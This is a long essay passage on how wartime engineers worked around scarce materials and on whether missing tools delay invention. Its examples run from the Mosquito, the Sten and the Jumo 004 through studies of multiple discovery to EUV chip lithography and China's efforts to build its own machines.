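Wood is much weaker than aluminium, but it is also much lighter. An aircraft's skin often fails by buckling, and a panel's resistance to bending grows with the cube of its thickness. Spruce has about one-seventh of aluminium's stiffness and one-sixth of its density. A spruce panel can therefore be six times as thick for the same weight, and along the grain it is

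6³ ÷ 7 ≈ 31 times as stiff.

Real panels gain less, because wood is weaker across the grain and glue adds weight. De Havilland glued thin birch plywood to both sides of a balsa core, which put the stronger wood at the surfaces, where bending stress is highest. The resulting aircraft was smooth, light and fast.

The company worked so quickly partly because it had built wooden aircraft for years, including an airliner with the same kind of layered skin. The Mosquito's weakness was its glued joints. Several broke up in India and Burma in 1944, and investigators disagreed over whether careless gluing or the wet climate was mainly to blame. Inspectors could not easily see a bad joint inside a finished wing.

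### The loose fits of the Sten gun

The British army left many of its weapons in France in 1940, and the American submachine guns it bought as replacements were expensive. Two designers at Enfield responded with the Sten, which was first tested in January 1941 and was in production by the end of the year. Factories made about four million, largely by welding together steel tube and pressed sheet. Some workshops had never made a weapon before, and one manufacturer was a toy company.

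Many guns lock the breech shut while the bullet is in the barrel, and the locking surfaces have to fit closely. The Sten relied on a heavy bolt with only a spring behind it, a principle already familiar from submachine guns of the First World War. The explosion pushes the bullet forwards and the bolt backwards with equal momentum, so the distances they travel are in inverse proportion to their masses. If a 7.5-gram bullet travels 200 millimetres along the barrel and the bolt weighs 600 grams, then, ignoring the gas and the spring,

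bolt movement = 200 × 7.5 ÷ 600 = 2.5 millimetres.

The bolt's weight kept the cartridge almost entirely inside the chamber until the bullet left. This made a precisely machined lock unnecessary, and the bolt could slide loosely in its tube.

The Sten's simple design made it less safe and less reliable. If a soldier dropped an early Sten on its butt, the bolt could jump back, pick up a cartridge and fire it. The magazine, also made of pressed sheet metal, jammed if its lips bent even slightly. The lips therefore still had to be made accurately, as did the barrel and chamber.

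### Saving nickel in the Jumo 004

The Junkers Jumo 004, the jet engine of the Messerschmitt Me 262 fighter, combined several workarounds. The first version, the 004A, ran in October 1940 and contained more nickel, cobalt and molybdenum than Germany could spare for mass production. Junkers soon began to design a 004B that would be built from *Heimstoffe*, or home-produced materials, according to *The hun is not always ahead of us in secret weapons* (Budrass, 2018).

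Junkers used mild steel coated with aluminium for the combustion chambers and some other hot parts. Bare steel oxidises at red heat and sheds its surface as scale, but aluminium forms a thin oxide that keeps the oxygen out. A coating does not stop creep, so the method suited only parts that carried little load.

Junkers first made its heavily loaded turbine blades from Tinidur, a steel with 30% nickel, and later also from Cromadur, which had manganese instead of nickel. Neither withstood heat as well as the British nickel alloys. For later engines, Junkers folded sheet metal into hollow blades and blew air from the compressor through them. The air cooled the blades, which made them creep much more slowly. Hollowing alone does not reduce the stress in a blade of uniform cross-section, because it reduces the centrifugal force and the area of metal bearing it in the same proportion.

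The 004B weighed 100 kilograms less than the 004A and used far less nickel. *Early German gas turbine development*, a doctoral researcher's post on an aviation forum, uses published figures to estimate that some 6,010 engines took about 40 tonnes of nickel in total. That is less than 7 kilograms each, compared with perhaps 50 for a piston engine, though the researcher was unsure what the larger figure included. The chromium saving is less certain. Some accounts say chromium use fell by two-thirds between the two versions, but according to the same post, the partial change to Cromadur raised it again.

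The change took more than three years. The air ministry decided on mass production in May 1943, but that autumn blades were still breaking because they vibrated in time with the engine. Max Bentele, an engineer from the rival Heinkel project, diagnosed the fault in December, and Junkers fixed it by shortening the blades slightly and running the engine a little slower. Junkers built 234 engines in the second quarter of 1944 and 894 in the third.

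### When a short life was good enough

Units had to replace a 004B after 25 hours. In his review of Hermione Giffard's *Making Jet Engines in World War II*, Russell cites her figure of 150 hours between overhauls for the British Welland and her estimate that about a third of the German engines never entered service because of poor quality.

Such short engine lives had other causes besides scarce metal. *Any good data on life of the Jumo 004?*, a forum discussion, quotes an overhaul life of 15 hours for the American J47 in 1948, when the United States had no comparable shortage of nickel. The figure is second-hand, but it suggests that any new jet engine of the period might have worn out quickly.

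A short engine life also mattered less in wartime. In 1942 German officials studied how long aircraft lasted in service. Budrass reports that a Messerschmitt Bf 109 survived an average of 65 hours on the Eastern Front, and a Focke-Wulf Fw 190 in the west only 25. The ministry still required engines to run 100 hours between overhauls. As a result, many were lost with most of their life unused.

Giffard's labour figures, as Russell relays them, give a rough idea of what the 25-hour limit cost. A Jumo 004 took 700 man-hours to make. A piston engine took 3,000, though the makers of certain BMW engines got this down to 1,250 by the end of the war. An Me 262 needed two jets. If a unit discarded each engine when its time was up, the engine labour for one aircraft was

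number of engines × man-hours per engine × aircraft life ÷ engine life,

with at least one full set of engines.

| Average life of the aircraft | Two Jumo 004s at a time | The same, if a third of engines are unusable | One piston engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 hours | 1,400 man-hours | 2,100 man-hours | 1,250 to 3,000 man-hours |
| 65 hours | 3,640 man-hours | 5,460 man-hours | 1,250 to 3,000 man-hours |

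The jets could save labour only if the aircraft did not last long. Overhauling worn engines would have improved the jets' figures for a longer aircraft life, and jets and piston fighters may not have had equal losses. The man-hour figures also don't show who did the work. Deutsches Museum's *Turbojet engine* records that about 2,400 of the engines came from the underground Mittelwerk, a tunnel complex where prisoners also built V-2 rockets. Thousands of slave workers died building such sites.

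### Whether nickel was the binding limit

People often attribute the hollow blades directly to Germany's nickel shortage. Korhonen's *Necessity is the mother of inventors (my PhD lecture, 12.12.2017)* (2017) examines this belief in one of two case studies of invention under scarcity.

The amounts of nickel make the explanation doubtful. Germany consumed 9,500 tonnes in 1944 and had 7,900 tonnes in stock, while the Jumo 004's entire production run used about 40 tonnes. According to *Early German gas turbine development*, the roughly 83,000 jet engines planned by January 1946 would have required about 250 tonnes with hollow blades and about 820 tonnes with solid Tinidur blades. Hollow blades would have saved about 7 kilograms per engine. Replacing a piston engine with a jet would have saved several times as much, even with solid blades.

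The forum post proposes that the workaround partly created the shortage. BMW had run a turbosupercharger with air-cooled blades at 900°C in 1938, so officials knew that a turbine could work with little nickel and felt able to allocate little. In 1944 they asked for a version of another jet engine, the BMW 003, with no more than about 0.6 kilograms of nickel. Hollow sheet-metal blades were also easier for unskilled workers to make, which might have been reason enough to adopt them. On this account, German factories could have continued with solid blades if the hollow ones had failed. The first production version of the 004B did have solid blades, and Korhonen says that the war ended before the cooling invention was widely used.

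Nickel could still have been hard to get, even though the share needed was small. If 200 arms programmes had each asked for another 40 tonnes, they would have needed 8,000 tonnes, more than the whole stock. Officials also had to plan for a war of unknown length, and Krupp had held back a blade alloy with 60% nickel because it expected a shortage. So nickel probably influenced the design. But given the size of national supplies, and because vibration was still breaking the engine's blades late in 1943, it is unlikely that the lack of a few more kilograms per engine was the only obstacle to a German jet fighter.

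### Makeshift or design for mass production

Historians disagree over whether the German jets were desperate substitutes. Giffard called the German jet an "ersatz" engine, a cheap replacement for the powerful piston engines that German industry had failed to produce. Key.Aero's *Wartime German jet engines were made on a vast scale* puts German output at more than 6,500 engines, nine times Britain's. Britain concentrated on design instead, and Giffard's *Making Jet Engines in World War II* credits Britain with an unrivalled range of designs at the end of the war.

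Budrass attacked this as a slur on serious engineering. He writes that German engineers remembered the bad substitutes of the First World War and were determined to make products from domestic materials that were at least as good as the originals. The ministry had planned to spend about 25 million marks on rocket engines and jets in 1940 and 1941, long before the worst shortages. In his view, Junkers set out to build a powerful, reliable engine suited to mass production, and largely succeeded.

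In her reply, *What is technical success?* (2018), Giffard denied having belittled the engineering. By "ersatz" she meant that the engine was inferior to piston engines on some important measures, whatever its materials. Citing the ministry's files, she maintained that officials knowingly gave up reliability, performance and even safety to get jets into the air quickly and in quantity.

Budrass has strong evidence about how the project began. Messerschmitt told the ministry in 1938 that propellers and ordinary wings became inefficient at very high speeds, so there was a good technical reason to want a jet before anybody needed a cheap engine. Budrass's evidence that the engine was mature by 1943 is weaker. He relies partly on the ministry's head of engine development, who said in May of that year that the jet was "technically more mature than any aero-engine". The official said this at the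 meeting that approved mass production, several months before Bentele identified the vibration fault.

Giffard's account fits the later decisions better, especially as Budrass himself describes how the ministry lowered its quality standards. But an engine can be developed for speed and later put into production because it is cheap to make. The dispute is partly about which stage should define the engine, and the 25-hour life is compatible with both views.

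### Substitutes that failed

Japan's experience with the German DB 601 aircraft engine shows how badly substitution could go. Kawasaki and Aichi built this twelve-cylinder engine under licence, so they started with a proven design.

Kawasaki's version powered the Ki-61 fighter, and its crankshafts and bearings gave constant trouble. The connecting rods turned on rollers, which touch the shaft only along narrow lines, where the pressure is so high that a soft spot or a small error in shape can start a crack. Japan was short of nickel, which makes hardened steel tougher, so Kawasaki had to use less of it. The company was also losing skilled men to the army and did not have enough good machine tools. These shortages came together, so it is difficult to tell which was the binding limit, or whether any single one was.

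Kawasaki spent years trying to make a German aircraft engine with poorer steel. The engine did badly, a more powerful version did even worse, and by early 1945 about 275 finished airframes had no engine. Kawasaki got usable aircraft only when it gave up on the German engine and fitted the airframes with an air-cooled Mitsubishi engine that had its cylinders in a ring. This engine was much wider than the fuselage, so the engineers had to reshape the aircraft's nose around it. The first conversion flew in February 1945, a few months after work began. The new fighter, the Ki-100, was somewhat slower but far more dependable.

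German attempts to imitate the Mosquito also failed. Focke-Wulf designed a wooden night fighter, the Ta 154, around a special glue. After bombing stopped production of the glue, a replacement reportedly damaged the wood, and aircraft broke up in flight in 1944. Heinkel's He 162, a small jet fighter built partly of wood, lost its first prototype to a failed glue joint within days of its maiden flight that December. Budrass describes it as hastily developed and poorly tested. Heinkel took about three months to get the He 162 into the air, compared with about eleven for de Havilland's Mosquito, so the rush may have done as much harm as the lack of suitable glue.

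### What the successful workarounds had in common

The quick successes used materials and methods that already existed. The Treasury had idle silver, De Havilland knew how to build in wood, and the Sten's designers used a familiar kind of bolt. German engineers had tested cooled blades in turbosuperchargers before they put them in a jet. In each case, a designer had to recognise that a known method would work and then find the faults it brought. That took about a year for the silver magnets, the Mosquito and the Sten, and three years for the Jumo 004B.

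The substitute's shortcomings also had to be ones that its users could accept. A fighter that would probably be lost within 65 hours did not need an engine that lasted for hundreds of hours, and Watt's piston rod could tolerate a millimetre of sideways movement. The Japanese crankshaft had no such margin, because the same steel had to be hard enough for the rollers and tough enough not to crack. A designer could sometimes find a margin that others had missed, as the German officials did when they compared how long engines and aircraft lasted.

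Some workarounds turn out better than what they replace. Korhonen's other case was flash smelting, which the Finnish company Outokumpu developed during an electricity shortage after the Second World War. The process extracts copper by burning finely ground ore in a stream of air or oxygen, so that the sulphur and iron in the ore supply much of the heat. According to *Constructed solutions to constructed constraints*, a thesis on scarcity and invention, it greatly reduced the energy needed for smelting and at one time produced as much as 60% of the world's primary copper. Its advantages did not depend on the shortage, so an earlier designer might have had reason to develop it without one.

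The wartime workarounds reduced the number of parts that required scarce metal or skilled machining, which let factories make many more machines from the same supply of both, but none removed the need for precise manufacture. The Mosquito had a wooden airframe, but its two Rolls-Royce Merlin engines were as demanding to make as those of any metal aircraft. The Sten still needed a rifled barrel, and the Jumo 004 still needed a compressor with eight rows of blades spinning at 8,700 turns a minute.

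## Evidence from many inventions taken together

Watt's engine, Edison's lamp and Whittle's jet became standard examples partly because a new tool, pump or alloy appeared shortly before each success. Such cases cannot show how often the lack of a tool or material delays an invention, because writers who collect them leave out inventions that needed no new tools or materials, and new tools that led to no invention.

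Coincidence would supply plenty of examples even if tools made no difference. Suppose that a notable new tool or material appears in some trade once every ten years on average, at random times. The chance that at least one appeared in the five years before a given invention is

1 − e^(−5/10) ≈ 39%.

A historian who looked through 100 inventions would therefore find that a relevant tool had appeared just before about 39 of them by coincidence. Good records can expose some of these coincidences, but measuring how often inventions really waited for a tool requires choosing the inventions without knowing whether they did, and then counting.

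### Inventions made more than once

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the Columbia University sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently. They searched biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901, according to Kevin Kelly's *Convergence* (2010). They named five claimants to the steamboat and six to the electric railway, and asked whether the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

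If an invention depended on one person's genius, other people would rarely arrive at it at the same time. When several do, something they share has probably changed. Ogburn and Thomas thought it was the stock of earlier inventions. On that view, a brilliant designer would save little time, because ordinary inventors would soon make the same thing.

But the change could also be a new market or a published discovery. The sociologist Robert Merton's paper *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* gives two conditions for a discovery to become virtually inevitable: the necessary knowledge and tools must have accumulated, and enough investigators must be paying attention to the problem. Suppose that N people work on a possible invention independently, and each has a chance h of succeeding in any year. Then

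average wait ≈ 1 ÷ (N × h) years.

If h, each person's chance of making the invention in a given year, is 1%, ten people take about ten years and a hundred people take about one. A cluster of inventors may therefore mean that a tool has just become available, or that a new market has led many more people to work on something that was possible long before.

Many of the inventions that such lists group together were also not really the same. The Marquis de Jouffroy ran a paddle steamer in 1783, James Rumsey's boat of 1787 used a jet of water to move, and Robert Fulton started a successful passenger service in 1807. The early electric locomotives ran on batteries, which made them far too expensive to use, and practical electric railways came decades later, with good generators. *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a history that names 23 inventors of the incandescent bulb before Edison. People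 invented short-lived bulbs repeatedly before anyone could make a useful one, and a list of only durable bulbs would include hardly anyone except Swan, Edison and a few rivals.

Some races were very close. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office, according to Brian Potter's account, quoted in the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025). But as the economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, a list made by searching for such races cannot show how common they are.

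Clancy looks instead at studies that start from all the work in a field. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 1.2% said that somebody had beaten them to their current result. They were presumably about halfway through their projects on average, so he doubles this to roughly 2.5% per project. Structural biologists, who deposit their models of proteins in a confidential database before publication, duplicated one another's work in 2.9% of cases. Between 1998 and 2014, American patent officials made 1,329 decisions about which of two applicants had invented something first, equivalent to about 0.02% of the patents from a comparable period. The hundredfold difference between papers and patents suggests that the measured rate of duplication depends heavily on what counts as the same idea.

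If an idea has a 2 to 3% chance each year of occurring to somebody else, the chance that nobody has it within twenty years is between

0.97²⁰ ≈ 54% and 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%.

Ideas that look important attract more people. For example, the most popular group of related proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as a typical group. If a gap has a 10% chance of ending each year, a figure Clancy chose as an illustration, the chance that it lasts twenty years falls to 12%.

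Mathematics is a useful comparison because it needs no workshop. American and Soviet mathematicians worked largely apart during the Cold War. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on one problem for 20 years, found that Soviet researchers had already done a lot of work on such problems. This suggests that ideas can go unnoticed for decades even when no tool is missing. A designer with more ideas and the same workshop would therefore save little time in a crowded race like the one for the telephone, but could save decades on inventions whose value few people had recognised.

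### Skills that passed from one industry to the next

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg explained in a 1963 article how an industry could get tools it had not paid to develop. American makers of guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars all had to drill, mill, turn and grind metal, and they shared problems such as friction and overheating. Machine-tool firms solved a problem for one of these industries and then sold the solution to the others, a pattern Rosenberg called technological convergence. During the Civil War, for example, Brown & Sharpe of Rhode Island designed a milling machine for a musket maker to cut the spiral grooves in drills, and later sold the same type of machine to many other trades.

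On Rosenberg's account, what a workshop can make depends partly on what customers in other industries have already paid for. A clever bicycle designer in 1840 could not have ordered tools that were only developed later, for gun and sewing-machine makers. But Rosenberg followed skills that did spread, so his history has the same selection bias as a list of famous inventions.

Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, describe a similar spread of skills in England and then test how much it mattered. Lancashire's watchmakers cut gears for early spinning machines, and insurers listed a textile mill's machinery as "clockmaker's work". At one mill in 1799, this machinery was insured for £950, compared with £350 for the waterwheels, shafts and other power equipment. In 1791 the engineer John Rennie complained that cotton firms had hired away many of London's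 best clock and instrument makers. Some firms that built textile machines later made machine tools and locomotives.

To test the effect of these skills, Kelly and colleagues compared the 41 counties of England. They measured textile manufacturing by the share of men who worked in it in 1831. No census recorded mechanical skill in the 1790s, so they used the 1851 census to find male mechanics and toolmakers over sixty, most of whom would have started their apprenticeships in the late 1790s. They assigned each man to the county where he was born.

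They estimated that, with wages and access to markets held constant,

textile share ∝ (share of mechanics)².

A county with twice the share of mechanics would have had about four times the share of men in textiles, though the data fit anything from about two to eight times (an exponent of 1 to 3). Skill, low wages in the 1760s and access to markets together account for 70% of the differences between counties. Literacy, local banks and distance from coal added almost nothing, and Kelly and colleagues kept that conclusion in the version they published in 2023.

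Cause and effect might run the other way, since a growing textile industry could have turned local boys into mechanics. The researchers therefore used evidence of skill from before most of the growth, the fees that watchmakers charged apprentices between 1750 and 1780. Fees should have been low where many skilled masters competed for apprentices. When the researchers predicted each county's skill from these fees, the estimated exponent rose to 3.2, but the plausible range widened to roughly 0.8 to 5.5. They also found that mechanical skill did not predict the location of trades that had changed little, such as shoemaking and woodworking.

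Some of the results fit less well. The number of watchmakers, locksmiths and gunsmiths in a county explained little, although watchmakers are central to the argument. Kelly and colleagues suggest that such men had retrained as machine builders or had taught machine builders, which is reasonable but hard to check with a census taken fifty years later. Mechanical skill also failed to predict where metal production grew, because this growth depended on coal and on much older centres of ironworking. The study measures where an industry expanded, so it is better evidence about using and improving inventions than about first making them. Any competent carpenter could build the spinning jenny, the earliest of the major cotton machines.

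The same paper's comparison with France comes closer to testing how a better designer fares in a worse workshop. French engineers led Europe in the theory of machines, and a French textbook of 1790 covered steam engines better than anything in English. Jacques de Vaucanson built a lathe with a slide rest around 1750, and a man named Senot built a screw-cutting lathe a few years before Maudslay, but nobody in France developed either machine further. Sheffield steelmakers soon copied Benjamin Huntsman's method of melting high-quality steel in clay crucibles, but French manufacturers could not do so reliably, even with strong government support.

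France also went through a revolution and long wars, so its weaker workshops cannot explain everything. But the steel failures are good evidence that knowing a method is sometimes not enough to make it work. Furnace workers learned how to handle their local coal through long practice, and drawings did not record this knowledge. France gained some of this skill by hiring British artisans, which was probably faster than training its own.

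### Circuits assembled at random

Computer models can repeat the history of an invention, which historians cannot. In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, Arthur and Polak (2004) simulated the invention of logic circuits, which turn patterns of ones and zeros into other patterns. The program started with one part, the NAND gate, which gives a zero only when both inputs are one. At each step it randomly chose up to 12 existing parts, wired them together, and compared the result with a list of useful functions. It kept the new circuit as a part for later circuits if it came closer to one of these functions than any earlier circuit, or did the same job with fewer parts.

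The program was given a list of goals chosen to lead towards addition, and within 64,000 steps it produced a circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers. More than 10¹⁷⁷⁵⁵⁴ functions are possible with that many inputs and outputs, so it could never have found this one by luck in a single attempt. Arthur and Polak then removed one intermediate goal, the full adder, which adds two binary digits and a carried digit. Without it, the program failed to find even a circuit for adding two-digit numbers in a million steps.

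A small example shows why intermediate goals help so much. Suppose that a device has six parts, each with ten possible versions, and works only when all six are right. A blind searcher may need

10⁶ = 1,000,000 trials.

If each correct part is useful by itself, the searcher can settle one part at a time and needs at most

6 × 10 = 60 trials.

The simulation therefore depends on a searcher who understands nothing about addition. An engineer who understands addition can draw a two-digit adder with fewer than twenty NAND gates in a few minutes. The circuit will probably contain full adders, but nobody needs to have found a separate use for them first. Arthur and Polak accept that real inventors seldom combine parts at random, and note that engineers already know how to design efficient circuits.

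Every part in the simulated world also works perfectly and costs nothing to copy. The model leaves out manufacturing errors, weak materials and untrained workers, so it is weak evidence on whether a workshop limits a good designer. It does suggest that a better designer could skip many of the intermediate products that trial and error relies on. In a real economy those products also bring in money, as light bulbs did for the makers of vacuum pumps, and a designer who skipped them would have to find that money elsewhere.

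### Instruments and discoveries

Tools can also limit what a designer knows. In a 1984 article, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price argued that new instruments and laboratory techniques often lead to both scientific discoveries and new technologies, and that theory had received too much of the credit. For example, Dutch spectacle makers produced the first telescopes without any astronomical theory in mind, and Galileo discovered Jupiter's moons after building a better one.

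Alexander Krauss of the London School of Economics recently tested this idea on hundreds of major discoveries, including those that won Nobel Prizes in science. He argues that all of them required advanced methods or instruments. His collection is much broader than Price's examples, but it includes only successes. It can show that a discovery required an instrument, but not that the lack of the instrument was what held the discovery back. To show that, he would also need to count the instruments that revealed nothing important for decades and the discoveries that scientists could have made with older instruments.

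Krauss's methods include statistics as well as physical equipment such as particle accelerators. A brilliant designer could invent a statistical method at a desk, but would need someone to build the accelerator. Improving a physical instrument sometimes takes only a better idea, such as the thinner collector that let vacuum gauges measure lower pressures.

Instrument making also improved workshops directly. Morgan Kelly's *Connecting the Scientific and Industrial Revolutions* (2022) attributes much of Britain's success with complicated machines to craftsmen who had learned their trade making instruments for navigation and surveying.

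### Inventions that needed nothing new

The late invention of John Kay's flying shuttle is hard to explain by a lack of tools. Weavers had always passed the shuttle, which carries the crosswise thread, from one hand to the other. In 1733 Kay put a wooden box at each side of the loom to catch it, and attached a string and handle so that the weaver could jerk it across at high speed. He used it for weaving wool, which had been England's main industry since the Middle Ages. Crawford (2022) treats a delay as puzzling only if an invention was technically possible and had a market, and the flying shuttle had met both conditions for centuries.

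Anton Howes argues in *Is innovation in human nature* that better incentives cannot explain the timing either. Competitors copied Kay's patented design without paying him, and angry weavers reportedly drove him to France. Howes concludes that most people never think of improving things unless they pick up the habit from someone else. He compares Kay with the one person at a conference of hundreds who wrote their name on both sides of a name tag, so that it could still be read when it flipped over. On this view, people who looked for improvements were scarce in 1700, and a designer with more ideas could have helped weavers enormously with the tools they already had.

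The economist John Kay, who is not closely related to the inventor, thinks the inventor more likely fled his creditors than angry weavers. This does not weaken the evidence that the shuttle could have come much earlier. A stronger objection to Howes is that he chose a striking example, just as other writers chose Watt. He says many more inventions of the period were equally easy, but one essay cannot show what share they made up.

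Brian Potter made a rough estimate of how soon 166 major inventions appeared after they became possible, and (Roughly) Daily reproduces his results. He asked Claude, an AI model, for the earliest date at which someone could plausibly have made each invention and the earliest date at which making it would have been straightforward. The actual invention came within 50 years of the straightforward date in 90% of cases, and within 50 years of the plausible date in 64%. Thirty inventions came more than a century after the plausible date, and all but one of these were made before 1900. Three-quarters of the inventions made since 1900 appeared within ten years of the straightforward date.

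Some of the longest delays are misleading. Someone in antiquity could have built Drais's wooden two-wheeler, but a useful bicycle needed nineteenth-century manufacturing. Other long delays look like oversights, and Potter's examples include the safety pin and Thomas Blanchard's lathe, which copied irregular shapes such as gunstocks from a pattern.

The difference between the two dates gives some idea of how much exceptional ability might matter. If a very good designer could have made each invention at its plausible date, about 36% of the inventions could have come more than 50 years earlier, compared with 10% at the straightforward date. Potter describes the answers as an AI's best guesses and is not certain they are accurate. The model also had information about which tools came just before each success, and may have treated some of them as necessary when a different design could have worked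 without them.

Potter found that technology held inventions back far more often than science did, but he counts a good deal of knowledge as technology. For example, he classes the jet engine as limited by technology because it needed better compressors and heat-resistant steels, although compressors improved largely through a better understanding of airflow.

Marginal Revolution finds it reassuring that people usually invent useful things soon after they become possible. Short delays can still add up, however, because Potter measures each one from the date when the earlier inventions actually appeared. Suppose that a tool chain has ten tools, and that each arrives ten years after somebody could have made it. No single tool is very late, but without those delays the last one would have arrived

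10 × 10 = 100 years earlier.

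## Chip lithography and the attempt to rebuild a known tool chain

The most advanced chips depend on machines that print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them, and export controls keep them out of China. Chinese engineers are trying to build their own and meanwhile make advanced chips with older machines. They already know that EUV works and roughly how, so their progress is a test of how much time that knowledge saves.

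A factory builds a chip in layers on a *wafer*, a thin disc of silicon. For each layer, a machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and projects a pattern onto it from a *mask*. Chemicals then remove part of the film, and the factory etches or treats the silicon underneath. The finest pattern a single exposure can print has a pitch, the distance from one line to the next, of about

smallest pitch = λ ÷ (2 × NA),

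where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. Their limit is about 71 nanometres. An EUV machine with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33 has a limit of about 20.

### From a tin droplet to a wafer

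The light comes from molten tin. A nozzle shoots droplets of it, each about 30 micrometres wide, through a chamber kept at near-vacuum because air absorbs EUV. One laser pulse flattens each droplet and a stronger one turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost many of their electrons. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), the lasers fire 50,000 times a second and heat the plasma to 200,000°C. A droplet moving at 80 metres a second travels its own width in less than half a microsecond, so the laser pulses have to be timed to within a small fraction of that.

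Glass also absorbs EUV, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, and the faint reflections from all of them add up to about 70% of the light. A large curved mirror collects light from the plasma. The light then bounces off about ten more mirrors and the mask, which leaves

0.7¹¹ ≈ 2%.

The last six mirrors form the image. By a common rule, an image stays sharp if the typical error in the light wave is below a fourteenth of a wavelength, here about 1 nanometre. Reflection doubles any error in a surface, so if the six mirrors have independent errors of typical size σ, then

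2σ × √6 ≤ 13.5 ÷ 14, or σ ≤ 0.2 nanometres.

That is roughly the width of an atom, and hundreds of times finer than Herschel's telescope mirror needed to be. The German firm Zeiss takes months to make such mirrors. Polishers need a way to measure errors this small. In the 1990s, engineers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California compared mirrors with light leaving the tip of an optical fibre, which spreads out as an almost perfect sphere. Like three-plate scraping, this method did not require a better mirror to already exist.

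The mask is also a mirror, with the pattern in a material that absorbs EUV. The optics shrink the pattern fourfold, so sideways errors on the mask can be four times as large as those allowed on the wafer. Bumps are more serious, because one that raises the reflecting layers by a quarter of a wavelength, 3.4 nanometres, reflects light half a wavelength out of step and can print as a fault in every chip.

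Each new layer has to line up with those below to within about 2 nanometres. Silicon expands by 2.6 millionths of its length per degree, so warming a 300-millimetre wafer by a hundredth of a degree moves its edge about 4 nanometres further from the centre. The machine therefore measures marks on every wafer and corrects for the expansion.

### What held EUV up until 2019

In 1986 Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT reported printing images with extreme ultraviolet light, and many of his listeners did not believe him. American laboratories produced their own images within a few years. ASML told Reuters that it built its first working prototype in 2001, then spent billions of euros before the technology produced commercial chips in 2019.

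Much of the later delay came from the light source. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* traces its power from about 10 watts in 2007 to 40 in 2013, and The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's* dates 250-watt sources to 2018 and 2019. Power determines how long each exposure takes. Suppose that the film needs 20 millijoules per square centimetre, or about 14 joules for a whole wafer, and that other losses reduce the share of light reaching it to 0.5%. Then

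exposure time = 14 ÷ (0.005 × power).

| Source | Power (watts) | Exposure time for one layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | about 10 | 280 seconds |
| 2012 | 11 | 255 seconds |
| 2013 | 40 | 70 seconds |
| Early NXE:3400 machines | 125–150 | 19–22 seconds |
| 2018–19 | 250 | 11 seconds |

A lithography machine that costs as much as an airliner cannot pay for itself at a dozen wafers an hour, so engineers needed a more powerful light source. Part of the increase in power came from better lasers, and part came from flattening each tin droplet before the main laser pulse, which makes the tin give off more light for the same laser energy. Flattening the droplet was mainly an idea, and a better designer might have used it years earlier. But the engineers also had to stop tin from coating the collecting mirror, and they could only learn how quickly a mirror got dirty by running the source for long periods.

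The light source probably set the limit on volume production in 2012, when the machines could already print fine patterns, but slowly. It may not have been the only limit, because masks still had too many defects and makers were still developing the light-sensitive films. Chipmakers also needed the machines less urgently because they had found ways to print finer patterns with DUV. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC agreed to help fund ASML's research, which suggests that ASML did not want to bear the cost alone.

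### China's own EUV machine

Engineers in Shenzhen completed a prototype EUV lithography machine in early 2025, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. It produced EUV light but had not made a working chip by that December. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

The two people said that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without former ASML engineers. The project also used parts salvaged from older ASML machines and restricted components made by Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble parts while a camera films each desk, and those who succeed receive a bonus. As with Springfield's pattern muskets, examining a finished part does not show how closely a copy must match it.

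After failing to match the size of ASML's machine, which is about as big as a school bus, the team made its prototype many times larger to get more power. The prototype still lags behind ASML's machine, mainly because researchers have struggled to obtain mirrors like those from Zeiss. Making the prototype larger does not let them use less accurate mirrors.

If the project meets its 2030 target, it will have gone from a prototype to working chips in five years, compared with eighteen for ASML. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that China has the advantage of knowing that commercial EUV exists. But making a few working chips on a prototype is much easier than the steady production ASML's customers reached in 2019. The account also rests on anonymous sources, and nobody outside the project has tested the machine. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed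 to journalists in September 2026 that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no date for it.

Start-ups are working on separate light sources. In October 2026, Langdao Silex exhibited one that it said produced more than 15 watts and used 90% domestic components. Tom's Hardware reports that the light source is still three to five years from being a commercial product. An output of 15 watts would put Langdao about where the industry was in 2012, but The Vanguard USA relays a warning that the company probably measured the power at the plasma, whereas ASML measures it after the collecting mirror. Langdao's other figures support this, since a 1,000-watt laser that turns 2% of its energy into EUV gives 20 watts at the plasma.

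EUVIC Optics, which raised about $7 million in November 2026, is changing ASML's design instead of copying it. It plans to use solid-state lasers in place of ASML's carbon dioxide lasers, collecting mirrors assembled from many small pieces, and wider nozzles that should clog less often. Its founder says the prototype can already help inspect chips and develop light-sensitive films. Both tasks need much less power than printing chips in quantity, so they could bring in money while the company improves the light source.

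Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that experts in South Korea do not expect a viable Chinese EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thinks China's announcements may be meant to persuade the United States and its allies to relax export controls. State-backed projects also have to show results to keep their funding. These are good reasons to distrust the publicity about new light sources, but they apply less to the Shenzhen project, which its managers tried to keep secret.

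China is further along with DUV. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* identifies Aishengna, a state-owned Shanghai company, as the maker of China's first immersion DUV machines. The company reportedly planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, though the machines still needed testing and were far from matching ASML's.

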